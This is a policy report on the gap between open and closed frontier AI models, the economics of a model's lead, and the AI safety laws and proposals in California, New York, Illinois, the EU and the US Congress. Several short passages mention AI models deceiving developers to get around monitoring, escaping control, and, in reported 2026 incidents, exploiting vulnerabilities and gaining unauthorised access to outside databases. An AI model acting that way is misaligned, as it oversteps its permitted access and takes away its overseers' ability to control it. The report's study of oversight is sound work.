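In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open model Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. This fits the idea that followers have more trouble matching leaders on long tasks, although AISI considers the evidence from simulated networks weaker because it has fewer networks than short tasks. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to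 10 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model on cyber at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which a leader makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then others work out how it did so and catch up. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent period. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each period. Three periods are little evidence for such a trend, and they chose the models and benchmarks partly by judgement. The catch-up time also covers only the first model of each period, while leaders keep releasing newer ones. When Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus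 4.6 and 4.7.

The newest evidence conflicts. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind by Raschka's count, and it beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But it scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt its index so that developers could not train on most of the test, and the large gap is consistent with open models being more closely tuned to public benchmarks. Tom's Hardware adds that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to the outputs they need for distillation. That is a forecast based on press reports, so it deserves less weight than the measurements.

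### Many sellers, few earners

According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the same 27 months, the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 per cent, roughly halving each year. The number of companies offering the best quality available at any given price grew from two to eight in three years, and companies typically keep that position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

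The top position changes hands quickly too. GPT-4 had the longest run at the top of Epoch AI's index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google overtook OpenAI in November 2025, lost the lead in December, regained it in February and lost it again in March. Some of these margins were smaller than one point, well within the uncertainty of the scores, so it is more accurate to call the leaders close together than to call any of them the winner.

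Few companies can earn most of the revenue in such a crowded market because customers should choose a model based on the value of the task. AISI compared the costs of closed and open models on tasks that both solved every time. The closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Customers with tasks like these have little reason to pay for the closed model.

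A closed model can be worth its higher price if it is more reliable. Suppose it completes a harder task 90 per cent of the time for $15, while the open model completes it 70 per cent of the time for $6 (the success rates are invented). If success is worth *v* dollars, the customer gains on average 0.9*v* − 15 from the closed model and 0.7*v* − 6 from the open one, so the closed model is the better buy when success is worth more than $45. Followers can therefore win many lower-value tasks while the leaders keep the more valuable ones.

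Usage has spread more widely than revenue. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume OpenAI was selling to software developers in late March. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic still take most of the revenue that goes to AI start-ups. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes the same division, in which open models make a task cheap once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

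The OECD notes that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots, so customers may spend more in total even as token prices fall. This helps the leaders, who sell the models people trust with long tasks.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which, by 2045, four dominant AI companies each have $10 trillion of annual revenue but a profit margin of only 1 per cent, because competition has pushed prices down almost to the cost of running the models. The example does not explain how these companies would pay to develop better models. Elsewhere, Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is strongest when firms face rivals but can still profit from an improvement for a while. On that view, the profits a company earns in the months before followers catch up pay for its next model.

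### What could make a lead last longer

Measurements of the lag start when a closed model is released, but its developer can use it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming its training ended in mid-February 2026. With 114 days added to a public lag of four to seven months, the developer has a better model than any open one for roughly eight to eleven months. Followers also hold models back before release, so the real difference is probably somewhat smaller.

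Restricting access slows followers more directly, because they cannot distil a model they cannot query. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The OECD is concerned that selective access can also favour large companies in cloud computing, operating systems and cybersecurity. But a leader that sells its best model to few customers gives up revenue and may lose customers to a rival that sells more freely. Restriction is therefore most likely to last where the danger of misuse is high or where all the leaders restrict access together.

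The supply of open models also depends on companies willing to give them away. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of favouring closed releases and that Meta has wavered. Other companies, including Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection, have started releasing open models, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Nvidia has a lasting reason to continue, since free models increase demand for its chips.

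Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors with shrinking human involvement, could do the most to extend a lead. Suppose that each month of lead lets a developer's AI save it *g* further months of research, after allowing for whatever rivals copy. An initial lead of *L* months then grows to

L + gL + g²L + … = L / (1 − g)

as long as *g* is less than 1. A four-month lead becomes 5.3 months if *g* is 0.25 and eight months if *g* is 0.5. At 1 or above the lead grows without limit, and only then does the loop sustain itself.

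Developers' figures for the share of code or research that AI now does are weak evidence about *g*. If AI made half the work in a 100-day research project ten times faster and the other half took as long as before, the project would still take 55 days, which is only 1.8 times faster. Experiments are a likely bottleneck, since they account for most of the computing that AI companies use. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose what to count, and both have reason to impress investors.

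In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from AI-assisted research to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. Released models show no sign of a self-sustaining loop so far, since different companies keep taking the lead and open models remain within several months of the leader. The main weakness of this evidence is that a loop would begin inside a company, with models that outsiders cannot test.

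### How many months a lead is worth

A new model pays for itself only if its lead lasts long enough. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on one, including trial runs, and earns $1 billion a month in gross profit from work that open models cannot yet do. The developer breaks even after five months, so it makes $2 billion if followers take seven months to catch up and loses $1 billion if they take four. These figures are invented but plausible. Measurements of the actual lag fall on both sides of the break-even point they imply, so a change of two or three months could decide how many developers can afford to stay at the frontier.

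The market is most likely to stay concentrated for the newest and most demanding work, such as long software projects and advanced security research, where a failure costs the customer far more than the model does. Routine writing, summaries and short programming tasks are already close to commodities. A lead over open models is probably worth money for about six months after release. It could stay valuable for nine months or more where developers restrict access, while a lead over another frontier developer may last only weeks. The lead over open models may lose its value fastest in programming, even though coding agents did much to make Anthropic the largest seller. Interconnects expects open models to stay close behind in programming because public code is plentiful and software can check the results automatically.

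## What do laws and technical standards already demand of the largest developers?

A new model earns most of its money in the months before competitors catch up, so a safety rule that delayed its release would be expensive. The laws in force in December 2026 contain little that would delay a release. They require the largest developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, follow those plans, publish summaries of their tests and report serious accidents. California has imposed these duties since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union requires more, and its regulator has been able to fine developers that don't comply since August 2026. None of these laws sets a measurable standard for how safe a model must be.

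### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for a new policy. SB 53 carried out their recommendations with "a very light-touch approach", in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A late amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

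The law deals only with catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
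- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. They include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses the content, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. It can loosen the framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

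When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can publish these on the day of release, so the law creates no waiting period. For models used inside the company, the developer must send confidential summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

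Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, so the theft of a frontier model's parameters counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

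SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger or a violation to the state's attorney general. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the company must then prove that it had other, legitimate reasons for its actions.

New York and Illinois have borrowed most of this. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which repeats parts of California's list of framework topics almost word for word. The table draws on the California and New York statutes and, for Illinois, on two law firms' summaries, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

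| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report at release | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
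| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Two features of New York's law could make it stricter over time. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation, without new legislation. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, though the statement mostly lists owners and contacts, and the law gives the office no power to reject a model as unsafe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

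Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, and must have access to unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor can find that a company ignored its own framework, but a company that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass.

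The quality of these audits is hard to predict. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Such standards exist for company accounts but not for frontier models. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers often lack experience of formal audits.

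California adopted two laws in September 2026 to support independent auditing of AI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent bodies to assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Companies could already seek outside testing voluntarily, as CIO Dive points out. The new laws, as CBS News describes them, make such testing more credible but do not require frontier developers to undergo it. California bills signed in 2026 normally take effect on 1 January 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

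Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers release the same models across the country. The penalties are small. A $1 million penalty equals what Anthropic takes in every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Under the earlier condition for compliance, even if that penalty were certain, it would deter only cheating worth less than $1 million, unless the developer had something else to lose. Penalties for several violations can add up, but it would take a thousand of them to reach $1 billion. Compliance therefore depends mostly on the customers, staff and political goodwill a developer would lose if its violations were exposed.

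### Which developers the thresholds cover

All three states use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

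A common rule of thumb puts the computing used in the main training run at

C = 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters active at any one time and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of data would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The run would then occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and cost roughly $140 million.

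That is a large sum for a start-up, but less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The computing threshold therefore leaves out universities and small companies but still covers every leading developer. The revenue threshold spares newcomers that have trained a large model but do not yet earn much from it.

| Developer | Duties under SB 53 |
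|---|---|
| No model above 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue | None |
| Model above 10²⁶, revenue of $500 million or less | Basic facts about each model, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protection for whistleblowers |
| Model above 10²⁶, revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus a safety framework, risk summaries, regular reports on internal use and an anonymous channel for staff |

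A company with $499 million of revenue could release one of the world's most capable models without a safety framework or a published risk assessment. It would still have to report incidents, but in both California and New York the main penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the attorney general could not use it to fine the company for failing to report.

The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. If a start-up earned $100 million in 2026 and grew 14-fold in 2027, as Anthropic did between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, it would earn $1.4 billion and still count as small until January 2028. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could count as small for years. The affiliate rule prevents a developer inside a large group, such as SpaceX's AI division, from avoiding the duties by earning little from its models.

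A more serious weakness of the computing test is that it measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted soon after SB 53 passed that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year, a developer that needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations for a model this year could match it with 4 × 10²⁵ next year and have no obligations under the law. Distillation from a stronger model also reduces the computing needed.

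A company that adapts someone else's open-weight model will usually fall outside SB 53 too. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, so the original training run doesn't count toward the total for a company that only modifies the model a little.

California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the thresholds, but only the legislature can change them.

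### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets its main computing threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and has no revenue test. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. A developer like DeepSeek could therefore fall outside the American state laws but still have duties in Europe.

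Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, respect copyright and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their hardware against attack. Unlike SB 53, the act requires these developers to reduce risks whether or not they have promised to.

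In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, prepared by independent experts, that turns these general duties into detailed commitments. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to analyse four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is within that level. Because each developer sets its own level, two companies could both follow the code and accept quite different risks.

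The code also defines an incident more broadly than California does. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU's law, finds that seemingly minor differences over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation. These differences also leave a global developer with several sets of paperwork for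 one model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could have reached about $138 million. In 2027 the limit will be about $1 billion or more, because the company took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone. That limit is hundreds of times the largest single penalty in any of the three states.

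The Commission had held these powers for only four months by December 2026, which is little time to complete a contested case. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The size of the possible fines is therefore a better guide to the EU's strength than its enforcement record so far.

### How a technical standard gains legal force

The legal duties in Europe and America don't define what counts as a good test or an adequate safeguard. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail. A committee of experts, many of them from industry, agrees on the text of a standard, and companies can choose whether to follow it until a law gives them a reason to do so.

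The EU has a formal procedure for giving technical standards legal weight. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. Their committee drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it then has a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume that the company meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following the standard remains voluntary, but a company that chooses another method has to justify it.

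Europe's AI standards are late. The Commission asked for them in 2023 and originally expected them by April 2025, but the first major draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. The standards also deal more with high-risk uses of AI, such as software for hiring or lending, than with frontier models. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Frontier developers rely on the Code of Practice, which helps them demonstrate compliance but does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

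American state laws give outside documents legal force in a different way. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. If it breaks the federal rules, it also breaks state law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that opts in. Illinois also applies this approach to risk reduction and audits, according to Morrison Foerster.

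All three states also require developers to describe in their frameworks how they use national and international standards. Once a developer writes a particular standard into its framework, ignoring that standard becomes a violation, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. New York tries to limit this vagueness by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, a phrase missing from California's law.

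The best-known standards set out a process for managing AI. Under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. Certification shows that the organisation has such a system, but not that its models pass any particular test. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary and also describes a general process. CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, evaluates individual models, but developers do not have to reach a set level in its tests.

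A measurable standard might require a safeguard to block 99.9 per cent of attempts to obtain help with a biological weapon. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, an evaluator would need to see about 3,000 independent attempts all fail, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The result would hold only for the kinds of attack tested, and a new technique could suddenly make it worthless.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The slow progress of European standards supports this view. But a rule about process doesn't define when a model is too dangerous to release, and developers under pressure from rivals will tend to interpret it in their own favour. One solution would be to standardise how evaluators test models and let a regulator revise the required score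 as models and attacks improve.

### The White House Accord and the FTC inquiry

The US federal government has mostly preferred voluntary safeguards, as Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explains. Bills in Congress would make some of them compulsory, but none has become law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

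On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

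The accord includes all the leading American developers, even Meta, which had refused to sign Europe's code. If the companies honour their commitments, they could have outside auditors well before Illinois requires them in 2028. A company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty and risks only its standing with the White House, which matters most to firms that want government contracts or favourable export rules.

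Consumer law can give developers' public promises some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, can act against companies that deceive their customers, which could include a developer that advertised safeguards it did not use. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Such an inquiry can force companies to hand over internal documents, which SB 53 gives nobody a routine right to see.

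### What a year of SB 53 has changed

SB 53 made safety frameworks a legal requirement for large developers. The legislature found in 2025 that the major developers already published them voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Since January 2026, it has been illegal for a large developer to drop its framework, ignore it or mislead the public about it. AEI counts this as a real gain because the law now holds developers to their safety commitments.

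SB 53's most visible effect has been imitation by other states. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, credits it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. The study describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Several of the study's contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome. One writer went to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives the incident reports.

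California still has hardly any means of checking whether developers comply with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law secures "disclosure of intent", whereas catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues view the law more favourably, but they also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. SB 813 and AB 1405 are a first step towards that.

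Incidents in 2026 exposed another gap in SB 53's reporting rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that AI models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under the law, a developer must report such a break-in only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if the model also deceived its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk. The state may therefore never learn of the near misses that would teach it most. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The confidential summaries on internal use are currently the state's main regular source of information about the danger of such automation.

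Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents each year, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. A low incident count will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the models behaved well, that the definition of an incident excluded most of what went wrong, or that developers failed to report.

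## Who should check the developers, and who could stop a model?

American state laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans, but no state official can stop a model on safety grounds. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. In 2026, politicians and AI executives proposed several ways to create a similar power in the United States. The proposals differ most on how much proof a regulator would need and whether it could intervene while a company was still using a model only internally.

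### Private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a way to regulate AI without a large government agency. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to regulate developers so that they meet it. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules and check that its clients followed them. The regulators would compete for clients, which should encourage them to find cheaper and better ways to inspect AI. The government would supervise the regulators and could revoke their licences.

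Competition could also reward lenient regulators, and the government would struggle to identify them because disasters are rare. Suppose a careful regulator's clients together have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, while a careless regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance. The careless regulator still has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped they would supply. California's SB 813 is a mild, voluntary version of this system.

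In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which most American brokers that deal with the public must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, and members' fees cover much of its cost. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

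Ramzanali and Lenhart raise a different objection, that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress, under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that approves its rules and reviews its decisions. An AI version would start with no comparable law to enforce and no agency above it. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the case. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight.

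The small number of frontier developers creates another problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can lose one without much harm. A similar body for AI might have half a dozen members, and any one of them could endanger its budget by threatening to leave.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the act would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The evaluators would also have to meet standards. In exchange, the act would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

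By November Trahan was rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Anthropic had meanwhile given members of Congress its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

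The draft makes it hard to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that the model would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, only a federal judge in Washington could order the developer to stop, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

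Hashim also objects that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. The judge would give no special weight to the department's opinion and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model in use.

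This imbalance matters because the cost of blocking a model is easier to prove than the harm that blocking it would prevent. A developer that earns $1 billion a month in gross profit from a new model can show the judge what a three-month ban would cost, but the department can only estimate the damage from an attack that has not happened.

In June, Anthropic had asked for much more. It wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation officials can ground an unsafe aircraft, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. But Anthropic also had reason to want a judge involved, because that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make it suspend access to its newest models. A court hearing would guard against a politically motivated ban. Congress could keep that protection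 while lowering the threshold and telling the judge to weigh both kinds of harm.

Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws. By early December, the company had published new principles but no replacement bill.

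### Amodei, Altman and a proposed ban

Anthropic's chief executive published the principles on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls them "an early outline" of legislation and rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the five principles:

- Developers would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release.
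- The government, or testers it approves, would test models and audit developers. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to that of employees.
- After a large gain in capability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one.
- More capable models would need stronger safety and security, and officials could block any that fell short.

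*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from the conservative website Hot Air, adds that Amodei suggests CAISI as the agency to set these requirements. CAISI could act before a danger became imminent, which Anthropic's own draft would not allow.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Even if training takes no time, a 90-day wait limits a developer to at most four rounds of improvement a year, and a 60-day wait to six. If each round multiplies research speed by 1.5, research becomes about five times as fast after four rounds and eleven times as fast after six. If each round doubles the speed, the gains are 16-fold and 64-fold. Progress could therefore still accelerate sharply, as Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objected in comments reported by Common Dreams. Amodei would let the agency lengthen the wait, but the agency would have to notice the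 acceleration in time.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how far superintelligent AI should exceed people's capabilities. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

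Developers would agree on these limits among themselves. Altman and Brockman do not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement. Altman had already urged Congress in June to reject government approval of models before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

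OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower scores are better.

Perplexity is a poor basis for an agreement between companies unless they all calculate it the same way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but the first divides it into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,250. If the first has a perplexity of 7.4, the second will score about 5.0 and look better than it is. Developers could correct for this by using the same text and measuring prediction per character. But perplexity would still not reflect the benefits of step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist,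 Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, according to Common Dreams. It would also pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. The pause would be easier to enforce than the ban because frontier data centres are hard to hide. The ban would need an agreed test for superintelligence, and none exists.

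Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the best argument for stopping sooner. They say that nobody can reliably predict what dangers a model may pose, so a regulator that approves models one at a time could give unsafe development official approval. Their argument is strongest for models that help build their successors, because the danger may come from a later model that nobody has tested.

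| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who tests and who pays | Who can block a model, and on what evidence | Internal training and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes; private regulators write the details | Private regulators, paid by developers | Private regulators, if a developer breaks their rules | Depends on the outcomes government sets |
| FINRA model | Industry body, with agency approval | Industry body, paid by members | Industry body, for breaches of its rules, with agency review | Possible, since FINRA inspects members' conduct |
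| FRONTIER Act | Congress | Outside evaluators who meet set standards | State courts keep their powers | Reviews of company practices; the rewrite adds audits of AI-led research |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress | Self-certified evaluators, paid by developers | Federal judge, on proof of a near-term catastrophe | Some rules on automated research |
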